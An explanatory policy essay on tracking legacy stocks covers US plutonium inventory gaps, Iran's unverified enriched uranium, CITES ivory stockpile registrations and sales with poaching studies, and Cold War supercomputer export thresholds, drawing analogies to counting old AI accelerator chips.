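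Enriched uranium is harder to trace. According to *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), it is the only main bomb material that still lacks an established forensic method. Fetter had suggested comparing uranium-234 with uranium-235 in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The 2021 study instead examined PTFE (Teflon), a plastic found in enrichment equipment. Uranium emits alpha particles that damage the plastic to a depth that depends on the isotope. By measuring how irradiated samples absorbed heat, the researchers could detect damage as slight as they would expect in a plant that had made enough material for one weapon. The result is promising, but a real plant may have replaced its PTFE seals or run at several enrichment levels. An AI accelerator's use leaves no comparable physical record, so a count of old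 chips would have to begin with sales records.

### When a small error is a large amount

A government may be unable to account exactly for its own nuclear material, even if it wants to. In February 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium. The country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes since 1944 and still had 99.5 tonnes in September 1994. Bombs and tests, waste, radioactive decay, transfers and other known causes accounted for about 9 tonnes of the difference. The remaining 2.8 tonnes were an "inventory difference", the gap between the amount on record and the amount staff could find.

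The department attributed this to poor measurements in the early decades, plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment, and errors in estimating what reactors had produced. These explanations are plausible, and the gap is only 2.5% of the plutonium acquired. But it equals 350 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, and no calculation can prove that none of it was stolen. Even a 1% accounting error on a stock of 100 tonnes would be 1,000 kilograms, or 125 significant quantities. An accounting system accurate enough for North Korea's reactor would be far too coarse for the American stock, because the amount needed for a bomb does not grow with the size of the stock.

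As of 2014, the United States and Britain were the only nuclear-weapon states that had disclosed how much highly enriched uranium and plutonium they had made and still held, according to Science & Global Security (2014). Russia treats its total plutonium production as a state secret. Wood, Reid and colleagues wrote after a Moscow summit in May 2002 that Russian officials claimed to be certain enough of the total but admitted informally that they lacked an adequate physical account of plutonium across the whole system.

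The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in the mid-2020s that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium. Roughly 140 tonnes of the plutonium was for weapons. The 2021 PTFE study cites the panel's estimate that past production of enriched uranium is uncertain by plus or minus 120 tonnes, and 120 tonnes is enough for about 5,000 weapons.

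### Stocks that the rules exempt

Much of this uncertainty concerns material that inspectors have no right to count. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep military material outside safeguards, and they place civilian plants under inspection voluntarily. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have only the older kind of agreement, which covers particular facilities and materials.

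Diplomats have proposed a treaty to ban further production of plutonium and HEU for weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate. The mandate did not settle whether the treaty should cover existing stocks. The established nuclear powers and India wanted it to apply only to future production. Pakistan argued that this would make India's advantage in existing material permanent. Because the conference acts by consensus, Pakistan could block the talks.

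Excluding old stocks would make it easier for countries with large ones to agree, but it would create the same problem as the exemption for old rifle magazines. If inspectors found weapons plutonium in a country after the ban, its government could say it had made the plutonium before the ban. Isotope dating might disprove this for recently separated plutonium. But a government could also reprocess old plutonium, which would remove the americium and make it look new, so a young sample would not prove a violation. Inspectors would need a record of the old stock to be sure, and many countries with such stocks do not want to provide one.

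Another exemption covers old contracts. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, decided that, except for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, they would supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The rule did not apply to agreements made by 3 April 1992, or by the date a supplier joined if that was later. Russia used this exemption to build two reactors at Kudankulam in India under a 1988 agreement.

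China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after it had agreed to build two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. It later agreed to supply two more and claimed that a pre-2004 agreement covered them too. The United States disagreed, but China built them. This resembles passing off new supply as old, except that the dispute was over what a genuine agreement covered rather than over a false date. A framework agreement that does not say how many reactors it covers gives a supplier room to add new ones.

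### Iran's uranium in late 2026

Inspectors started with a better count of Iran's material than of North Korea's because they had repeatedly measured Iran's declared uranium. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA put its stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

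Inspectors have not seen this material since the attacks. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material from peaceful use, which does not mean that inspectors found a diversion. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

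The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium* explains that inspectors rely on tracking material without long gaps, and that their confidence in an inventory falls when monitoring stops. Old measurements become less reliable evidence of what exists now, even though they were correct when made. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

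Iran has not given the IAEA the special report it owes on its nuclear material after the attacks. It has said that normal inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further strikes. Nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but had no access to the other main facilities.

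When inspectors return, the original figure will help them less than it seems to. If Iran presents 400 kilograms of its most enriched uranium and says the bombing destroyed the rest, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to search the rubble and contaminated equipment for traces of it, and they might not be able to tell whether an explosion had scattered the uranium or someone had removed it.

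## Ivory acquired before the trade ban

In October 1989, when governments agreed to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory, traders still held hundreds of tonnes of it. Ivory lasts for centuries, and a tusk from an elephant poached last month looks much like one from an elephant that died in 1970. Nuclear inspectors in the early 1990s could date a speck of plutonium, but customs officers had no routine way to date a tusk, so any exemption for old ivory depended on documents.

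### The pre-Convention exemption

The 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lists protected species in appendices. Appendix I covers the most threatened species and bans commercial trade in them, while Appendix II allows commercial trade with an export permit. The treaty covers only trade between countries, so each government decides whether to allow domestic sales.

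Article VII of CITES (1973) exempts a specimen acquired before the treaty's provisions applied to it, provided the exporting country certifies this. But the article did not define "acquired". A paper for the 1985 CITES conference noted that a re-exporting country could take the wording to mean "imported into my country before it became a Party". On that reading, a tusk shipped from Africa to Singapore in 1984 could qualify for the exemption, because Singapore did not join the treaty until 1986. Every country that joined late would have its own later cut-off date, and traders could store ivory there until it joined.

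In 1983, the CITES member countries had adopted a definition of "pre-Convention" that did not depend on when a country joined. After the 1989 ban, Singapore nevertheless used the pre-Convention exemption for ivory it had obtained before joining. The 1983 definition exempts much less ivory, because CITES had covered African elephants since the 1970s. Most of the ivory that traders held in 1989 predated the ban but was too recent to count as "pre-Convention".

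### The registration of 1986

Before the ban, CITES tried to control the ivory trade with export quotas. The 1985 conference also gave countries one chance to register the raw ivory they already held, by 1 December 1986. Countries without elephants could not re-export unregistered ivory from before 1986. Delegates wanted a closed list because they feared that countries would otherwise keep declaring newly poached ivory as "old stock".

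CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987) lists 118,884 tusks registered by twelve countries and territories. Singapore, which joined the treaty one day before the deadline, registered 55,819 of them, Hong Kong 28,477 and Burundi 17,848. All of Burundi's tusks and most of Singapore's had left their countries of origin illegally. The secretariat accepted them anyway, because the rules did not require proof of legal origin and neither country's law had previously forbidden the imports. The delegates had known some of the ivory would be illegal, but most had not realised how much there was.

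Registration made these tusks more valuable because their owners could now sell them legally. Burundi sent its whole registered stock, 89.5 tonnes, to Belgium within weeks. But a later CITES mission found that large-scale illegal trade through the country had continued after the deadline, and that large stocks remained there. In the late 1990s, African Wildlife Foundation's *Ivory Stocks Pile Up* reported that Burundi had 86 tonnes, the largest stockpile in Africa, although it had no elephants. Traders must have kept this ivory out of the registration or brought it in afterwards. They may have hoped for another amnesty because the first had been generous.

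The quotas had a similar weakness. Sudan set its 1986 quota at 12,971 tusks, which it described as its current stock, and exported all of them. For 1987 it set a quota of 21,500 tusks, which it described as its total stock. The report does not explain where these tusks came from. Sudan and Somalia, which also used its quota to sell a stockpile, together accounted for 72% of the tusks exported under the 1986 quotas.

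Traders also got around the rules by carving ivory, because CITES controls were looser for worked ivory and Hong Kong required no CITES documents for it. They were setting up workshops in places such as Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates to turn illegal tusks into carvings that were easier to export. The secretariat conservatively estimated that at least 300 tonnes of raw ivory left Africa illegally in 1986, compared with 188.5 tonnes exported under the quotas.

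### Hong Kong's 670 tonnes

The 1989 conference voted by 76 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to move African elephants to Appendix I. The ban took effect in January 1990. Hong Kong was then the centre of the world's ivory trade and held an estimated 670 tonnes, worth about £85 million, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong and the ivory trade* (1990). According to *Conservation of the African Elephant*, a briefing written during the conference, the secretariat had proposed exempting all existing stocks in what British officials called the "Hong Kong resolution". The delegates rejected the proposal.

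CITES lets a member opt out of a listing by entering a reservation. Britain entered one for Hong Kong for six months, to give traders time to sell their stocks. They exported only about 6 tonnes, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, because the main importing countries had stopped buying. An exemption from an export ban does little for sellers when other countries don't allow imports. Poaching in East Africa reportedly rose briefly after the reservation, because poachers thought the world market had reopened.

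The estimate of 670 tonnes was also wrong. In January 1990 Hong Kong began requiring a licence to possess commercial ivory, and the total fell to 474 tonnes. Officials attributed the 196-tonne difference to better data and a small amount of exports. If Hong Kong had kept the first estimate as its official count, traders could have added almost 200 tonnes of new ivory without exceeding it.

### The sales of 1999 and 2008

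African governments kept accumulating ivory after the ban. Rangers collected tusks from elephants that had died naturally or that they had shot for raiding crops, and police seized more from smugglers. In 1997 CITES moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II so that these countries could sell some of their stocks. According to India Environment Portal's *Pressure tactics*, the three could sell a combined total of up to 59.1 tonnes, only to Japan and only after 21 months, and a CITES committee could stop the trade if poaching increased. In 1999 Japanese buyers paid about $5 million for roughly 50 tonnes, or about $100 a kilogram.

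Nobody could measure the effect of this sale because nobody had collected comparable data on poaching beforehand. Save the Elephants' opinion article *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban* cites interviews in which ivory traders in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan said the auctions had not noticeably affected demand, but these traders had an interest in further sales.

Approval of a second sale took years, mainly because China wanted to buy. Opponents pointed out that the Chinese government had lost track of 121 tonnes of ivory over 12 years, according to Dialogue Earth. The CITES committee rejected China as a buyer in 2007, after a tied vote, and approved it in July 2008. That autumn, China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45 tonnes from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The auctions raised about $15.4 million, or roughly $145 a kilogram. The journalist Bryan Christy later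 reported that the Chinese and Japanese buyers had kept prices low by agreeing to bid on different kinds of tusk. In return for the sale, the four African countries agreed to wait nine years before asking to sell more.

### Why legal ivory could reduce or increase poaching

Supporters expected the sale to displace poached ivory by drawing some buyers to legal ivory, which would lower the black-market price and make poaching less profitable. Displacement is usually incomplete, though, because the lower price attracts other buyers to illegal ivory.

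Opponents feared that legal ivory would give smugglers cover, much as the label "recycled" did for new CFCs. They also expected it to make buying ivory respectable again, which would increase demand for both kinds. The economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar combine all three effects in one equation, in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity* (2016). In simplified notation, the change in the amount of illegal ivory is:

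*L* × (−*s* + *a* × *s* + *b* × *d*) ÷ (*s* + *d*)

*L* is the amount of ivory sold legally. When the price of illegal ivory rises, *s* measures how much its supply grows and *d* measures how much demand for it falls. Each legal tonne also creates *a* tonnes of extra demand for illegal ivory and provides cover that lets smugglers supply *b* extra tonnes at the same price.

Suppose that *s* and *d* are equal and governments sell 100 tonnes. Illegal trade falls by 50 tonnes if *a* and *b* are both zero, but rises by 20 tonnes if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. When *s* and *d* are equal, illegal trade grows whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, however large the sale is. Cheaper smuggling also lowers the black-market price while increasing the number of elephants killed, so a fall in that price does not show that a sale has worked.

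Legal stock can provide cover for smuggled ivory, as it did in China. China required an identity card with a small photograph for every legal carving larger than a trinket. Christy found that dealers kept the cards when they sold the carvings, then used them to pass off similar carvings made from smuggled tusks as legal, and the cards came to have a price of their own.

### Whether the 2008 sale increased poaching

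CITES had prepared for a second sale by setting up a programme to monitor elephant deaths, which began collecting data in 2002. Field staff at 79 sites in Africa and Asia record each carcass they find and how the elephant died. The standard measure is the proportion of these elephants that poachers killed. If staff search twice as hard, they should find about twice as many poached elephants and about twice as many that died of other causes, so the proportion should not change.

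Hsiang and Sekar used 562 annual figures from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013. They compared each site with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between sites, and looked for a sudden jump in 2008 on top of any gradual trend. The proportion had averaged 0.34 before 2008, and they estimated a jump of 0.13. They then converted the proportions into killings, using the average number of elephants per site that died naturally or that rangers killed legally:

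| | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Carcasses from natural or legal deaths | 13.57 | 13.09 |
| Proportion killed by poachers | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Implied carcasses from poaching | 7.0 | 11.6 |

The last row shows a 66% rise. Seizures in African countries rose by about 71% starting in 2009, a delay that fits the time smugglers need to move tusks to a port. To test whether the 2008 financial crisis could be responsible, Hsiang and Sekar looked at Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds, and the available figures on rhino, tiger and leopard poaching. None jumped in 2008.

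Critics soon reanalysed the data. According to the World Bank's research blog, the statistician Fiona Underwood, who had worked on the monitoring programme, found that the result depended on how much weight each site received. On the same blog, the economists Quy-Toan Do, Andrei Levchenko and Lin Ma argued that the jump appeared only at sites with few carcasses. At a site where staff find two carcasses a year, changing the recorded cause of one death moves the proportion by 0.5, and a simple average counts that site as much as one with a hundred carcasses. They also found no visible effect of the sale on ivory prices in Africa or China.

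A CITES advisory group added that illegal trade had begun to rise around 2007, before the sale. Hsiang and Sekar replied that they had never claimed the sale was the only cause of the increase. They also blamed the economists' result on statistical and coding errors, according to the World Bank's *Weekly links September 30*, and said the jump remained at sites with many carcasses. In their 2019 revision, weighting sites by carcass count changed the jump from 0.129 to 0.128. The point about prices is also consistent with their model, in which extra demand and cheaper smuggling could cancel out and leave the price unchanged while poaching grew.

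The revised analysis answers the objection about small sites fairly well, but timing remains a problem. CITES approved China in July 2008, and the researchers had only annual data because CITES would not release the monthly figures. If poaching stayed at its old level until July, the proportion in the second half of the year must have been around 0.60 for the year to average 0.47. Poachers would have had to respond very quickly, months before any of the ivory reached Asia. The jump also loses statistical significance when the analysis covers only the three years on either side of 2008, although its estimated size hardly changes.

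Poaching was probably much higher after 2008 than before, and the sale may plausibly have contributed. But there was only one sale to study and no second world market to compare it with, so the estimate of two thirds should not be treated as the effect of the sale. The supporters' prediction that the sale would reduce poaching has less support, since even the critics argued only that the sale had no visible effect. Hsiang had favoured legalisation before doing the work, according to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*.

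### Dating tusks with carbon from bomb tests

If old stocks had been entering the black market, some seized ivory should have been old. *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations* (Cerling, Barnette and colleagues, 2016) tested this with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Atmospheric nuclear tests nearly doubled its concentration in the air by the early 1960s, and the level has fallen steadily since. Elephants take in carbon-14 from the plants they eat, so ivory records roughly the level in the air when it formed.

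The method has four steps:

1. A technician drills a sample from the cavity at the base of the tusk, where the last ivory formed before the elephant died.
2. A laboratory measures *F*, the sample's carbon-14 level relative to a fixed standard.
3. The researchers convert *F* into a date with a line fitted to elephant hairs of known age: *F* = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year. A level of 1.05, for example, gives a death in early 2011.
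4. They subtract that date from the date of the seizure.

The carbon-14 level rose before it fell, so one measurement could match a date on either side of the peak. The researchers ruled out the earlier dates by also sampling the outer, older layers of some tusks. These contained more carbon-14 than the inner layers, as expected if the ivory grew while the level was falling. Each date is accurate to about a year and a half, enough to distinguish a recent death from one before 1989.

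Cerling and colleagues dated 231 ivory samples from 14 seizures of at least half a tonne each, made between 2002 and 2014. About 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one sample was more than six years old. It came from a tusk seized in Malaysia in 2012, about 19 years after the elephant died. Ivory from East Africa moved fastest, with about 35% of samples less than a year old.

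Leakage from old stocks therefore seems to have been a small part of the large-scale smuggling trade. But stolen stockpile ivory would probably travel together, so the strength of this evidence depends more on the number of shipments sampled than on the number of tusks. If one large shipment in ten had come mainly from an old stock, a random sample of 14 would still have a 23% chance of including none of them, though the chance would fall to 4% if it had been one in five. The study also ends in 2014, before seizures such as the 7.2 tonnes that Hong Kong customs found in July 2017. Theft from stores does happen. In 2014 Uganda's wildlife authority discovered that more than 1.3 tonnes of ivory had disappeared from its own store.

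The results also suggest that when dealers sold smuggled ivory as old stock, most of it was new. They can't show how often dealers did this, because the samples came from smugglers' shipments, not shops.

### Closing domestic markets

Smuggled ivory can be sold through legal shops, so several governments eventually banned most domestic sales too. China closed its licensed workshops and shops by the end of 2017. Hong Kong passed a law in January 2018 that gave traders until the end of 2021 to sell their stocks, without compensation, and exempted antiques from before July 1925. By that deadline, traders had had more than three decades since the international ban to run down their stocks.

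The United Kingdom's ban took effect in June 2022. It covers ivory of any age, with narrow exceptions that owners must register or have certified before selling:

- objects made before 1947 that contain less than 10% ivory
- musical instruments made before 1975 that contain less than 20% ivory
- small portrait miniatures from before 1918
- rare and important objects from before 1918

Sales to accredited museums are also allowed. The limits on ivory content make it less profitable to pass off new ivory as old, because a whole tusk or a solid carving would exceed them. Radiocarbon testing can help check the 1947 date, since ivory containing carbon from nuclear bomb tests must have grown after the early 1950s. The test would not detect a new carving made from a tusk that grew before the bomb tests.

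Japan still has a legal ivory market, supplied from stocks that include ivory it bought in 1999 and 2008. *Ivory Towers*, an assessment of that market from about 2017, cites a CITES analysis that found no recent evidence of large illegal flows from Africa to Japan. The same analysis described illegal exports from Japan to China and persistent gaps in regulation, and a separate study found extensive unregulated trade online. Since July 2019, Japan has required owners who want to register a whole tusk for sale to provide stronger evidence of its age, such as radiocarbon dating.

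### Stockpiles and the conference of 2025

Since 1997, CITES has asked its members to report how much ivory their governments and citizens hold, but it says the global figures are still incomplete. Even accurate records can be hard to check later. Sudan's stocks, which were mostly in private hands, lost 15% of their weight in storage, probably because the ivory dried out. So an inspector who finds that a stock weighs less than its records show can't be sure that any ivory is missing unless someone has also numbered the tusks.

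At the CITES conference in Samarkand in November and December 2025, Namibia asked to sell 46 tonnes of registered ivory and spend the proceeds on conservation and local communities, according to the Mail & Guardian. China and Japan supported the request. *CITES CoP20 Highlights* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a committee rejected it by 81 votes to 22, with 14 abstentions, after opponents argued that the sale would undo the work of ending the global trade. The committee also rejected Namibia's two proposals to sell rhino horn stocks, and the full conference confirmed the decisions on ivory and rhino horn, according to BBC News' *Namibia loses bid to overturn ban on rhino horn trade* (2025).

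Delegates at the same conference were still working on a definition of "stockpile", 36 years after the ivory ban. Harris and colleagues describe disagreements over whether the term should cover museum collections and ivory that police have seized but courts have not yet dealt with.

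## Export-controlled computers already in the field

A leading supercomputer can be slower than an office machine within twenty years, whereas ivory keeps its value for centuries. Western governments restricted computer sales to hostile countries from 1949, then repeatedly relaxed the limits as ordinary machines caught up with them, so they had little need to exempt old computers. The computers already sold still mattered, because once enough units of a model were in use, governments could no longer keep it from a determined buyer. Machines exported under licence also often carried conditions that someone had to enforce for years.

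### From CoCom's lists to a speed limit

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to decide which goods their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and kept a common list of controlled goods, and any member could block another's sale. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, reports that until the mid-1980s American exporters needed official approval for nearly every computer they sold to a communist country.

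Export controls on personal computers became impossible to enforce because factories around the world produced millions of them and sold them through many dealers. In January 1985 the US Department of Commerce lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. Officials then concentrated on supercomputers, which were made mainly in the United States and Japan. The two countries had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they listed the ten or so fastest machines by name, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

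A computer's MTOPS rating is calculated by combining the number of operations each processor could perform per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. An export official can work out the rating from the specifications without running a test program, so it does not depend on software. But two machines with the same rating may perform very differently on a real problem.

The table shows the thresholds that applied to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The later figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

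| Decided or announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures were general definitions of a supercomputer. The 1995 reform, which took effect in January 1996, sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any computer without a licence, while Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS. The government raised that limit to 6,500 in the 1999 round and stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in 2000.

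The threshold doubled about ten times in under eleven years, or once every 13 months, mainly because chips designed for ordinary workstations and personal computers kept getting faster. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed thresholds obsolete. In early 1993 an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise the limit because her company's products now exceeded it.

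Politics also helped loosen the controls. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes how the industry lobbied hard for the relaxations of 1993 and 1995 and won both. With the Soviet Union gone, American companies had less reason to accept lost sales, and allies had less reason to restrict exports. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, lets each member decide on its own exports, so a strict American limit could send customers to suppliers in other countries.

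The Clinton administration justified its July 1999 increase in export control levels by saying that computers below the new levels were "widely available" and "uncontrollable". Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), could not assess this claim because no law or regulation defined either term, as its report *Export Controls* (2000) explains.

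In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second. The United States had not yet put the new measure into its regulations when McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote the following month.

### What makes a computer controllable

Goodman and colleagues had proposed a way to define "uncontrollable" four years before GAO's complaint. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important military problems require very fast computers, some hostile countries can make use of such computers, and the computers have features that let governments control them. The third condition depends largely on the machines already in the field.

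They treat controllability as a matter of degree and name six characteristics that affect it:

- **Size.** A large machine that needs liquid cooling and a special power supply is hard to move or hide.
- **Number in use.** A maker can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand.
- **Price of the smallest version.** Many universities and company departments could spend up to about half a million dollars without special approval, so models below that price sold much more widely.
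- **Sales channel.** A maker that delivers directly knows its customers, while one that sells in bulk to dealers may not.
- **Ease of upgrading.** If owners can add processors themselves, a small machine that needed no licence can become a large one that would have.
- **Age.** Owners replace old machines and sell them, and the maker loses track of where they go. One maker said customers removed half its machines within four years and nearly all within eight to ten.

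The supercomputers of the early 1980s were easy to control in almost every respect. They were huge, cost tens of millions of dollars, and needed regular attention from the maker's engineers, who could see what the customer was doing with them. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used one during the Cold War.

By the early 1990s, workstation makers were selling machines with several processors that shared one memory. Dealers sold them by the thousand to banks and other businesses. Customers wanted computers that were small and could run for years with little help from the maker, but these features also made the machines difficult to control.

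Buyers could also connect many cheap workstations through a network. Governments could not stop this because the workstations and software were freely available. But networks of the time carried data between machines 10 to 100 times more slowly than the connections inside a proper parallel computer. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing separate images, but badly on weather forecasting, where each processor constantly needs results from the others. In one set of tests, few problems ran much faster when a cluster grew beyond 8 to 12 workstations. Goodman and colleagues therefore did not base the threshold on clusters, although they warned that the technology was improving fast.

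### Finding the threshold from machines already sold

The controllability analysis gives a lower bound, the speed below which a threshold would be pointless. Goodman and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. List the models that owners can easily move, upgrade and run without the maker's help.
2. Rate each model at the largest size an owner could build it up to, whatever size the maker originally sold.
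3. Count a model as uncontrollable two years after the first deliveries, by which time many are in use and a second-hand market is developing.
4. Take the fastest model that qualifies, and compare it with the best computers that the restricted countries make themselves. The faster of the two sets the lower bound.

The Challenge series from Silicon Graphics shows why the second step matters. In March 1994 the company's PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. The two-processor version fell below the threshold, and an owner could expand it by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and restarting it. The main obstacle was the price of the extra sixteen processors, about $67,000 each, rather than the technical skill required. Several thousand machines in the series were already in use. Silicon Graphics was confident that it knew where nearly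 all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained.

The lower bound by this method was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, when the legal threshold was still 1,500. American exporters were applying for licences to sell machines that a determined foreign buyer could get anyway. Computers made in Russia, China and India did not change the result, because American workstations had become more powerful than them. Goodman and colleagues expected the bound to reach about 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, based on models that manufacturers had recently introduced or were about to introduce.

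The upper bound depended on which military applications governments wanted to prevent. Goodman and colleagues used interviews and Pentagon databases to estimate the slowest computer that could usefully run each one. They found one group of applications at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, including the development of acoustic sensors and some radar imaging, and another starting at about 10,000, including detailed military weather forecasts. Very few applications fell between 4,200 and 7,000, so a threshold of 7,000 would give up almost nothing that could still be controlled. It would last until 1997, when ordinary machines were expected to pass it. The administration chose 7,000 MTOPS as the threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier.

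The result depends partly on the two-year delay, a judgement about how quickly machines spread. Goodman and colleagues note that workstation makers often make 70% to 90% of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so one year might be more realistic for some models. On that assumption, they expected a threshold below 7,000 to become increasingly obsolete in 1996, while one of 7,000 would probably last until early 1997. They spent only about three months on the study and thought the data on military applications poor. Still, the method required the government to state its assumptions, and someone could repeat it each year with sales figures and makers' brochures.

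The study also showed that the controls could no longer prevent much. A large share of the roughly 600 military research applications it examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. So did the design of a basic nuclear weapon, which Goodman and colleagues no longer considered a good reason to control computers. But about 250 of the world's 500 fastest installations were above the lower bound and remained controllable because they were expensive and few.

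Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control, they concluded that controls were still workable but much weaker than before. High-performance computers had many military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find one that was important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that needed a computer governments could still control.

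### Security plans for exported supercomputers

A government could approve the export of a supercomputer and keep some control over it by requiring a security plan as a condition of the licence. The plan might include round-the-clock surveillance of the site, software that recorded every job the computer ran, or limits on who could use it. In the early 1990s the United States asked little of close allies such as Britain. It required a security plan for exports to countries such as South Korea and Sweden, and for some others it also required a certificate from the buyer's government.

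In practice, much of the monitoring was done by the manufacturers' service engineers, whom Goodman and colleagues describe as the makers' "eyes and ears". This worked because owners could not easily repair, adjust or expand their supercomputers without them. The monitoring plans let outsiders check how an owner was using a computer as well as where it was. Goodman and colleagues did not count machines under these plans as computing power freely available to the country that held them.

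India's experience shows how much such a plan could restrict use. The country's weather bureau received a Cray X-MP supercomputer in the second half of the 1980s (Goodman and colleagues give 1986), with safeguards that kept other Indian scientists away from it. Those scientists were unhappy with the restrictions and the price of foreign machines, so Indian institutes began building their own from processors sold on the open market. The Param 8600, introduced in 1992, combined 64 such processors.

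In 1990, Cray asked for permission to sell India another supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. Johnston reports that industry cited the failed sale as proof that controls only create competitors, while supporters of controls replied that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work. Neither side could show what India would have done with the machine. But the controls did not stop India from getting a fast computer, and they gave it a reason to develop its own, which came with no conditions.

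### American computers in Russian and Chinese laboratories

Under the 1995 reform, a company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a Russian civilian buyer without applying for a licence. The company itself had to establish that the buyer was civilian. Hewlett-Packard and IBM had meanwhile applied for licences to sell computers to Russia's nuclear ministry, and the US government had refused.

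In February 1997 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold several to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, without a licence. Press reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers. GAO calculated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS by linking them.

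Silicon Graphics' chief executive said Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science, and that nobody at the company had recognised the laboratory under its official name. That was a poor excuse, because a 1995 Commerce Department directory listed the laboratory as a nuclear weapons designer, and the laboratory's own website made its work clear. American officials learned of the sale because Mikhailov boasted about it, which suggests that other sales could have gone unnoticed.

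Another 16 computers, made by IBM, reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Its head of computational mathematics had co-written a paper with Goodman and others on controlling such exports, *High-Performance Computing* (1994). The United States demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

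A case in China ended more quickly. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems sold a computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, and the computer was back in the United States by that November. In both countries the US government could identify the machine and its location, but it could not do so for most of the computers that dealers had sold.

### Visits after delivery

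Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which it passed in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and four government departments had ten days to object. Officials also had to visit every such machine after delivery to check who was using it and for what.

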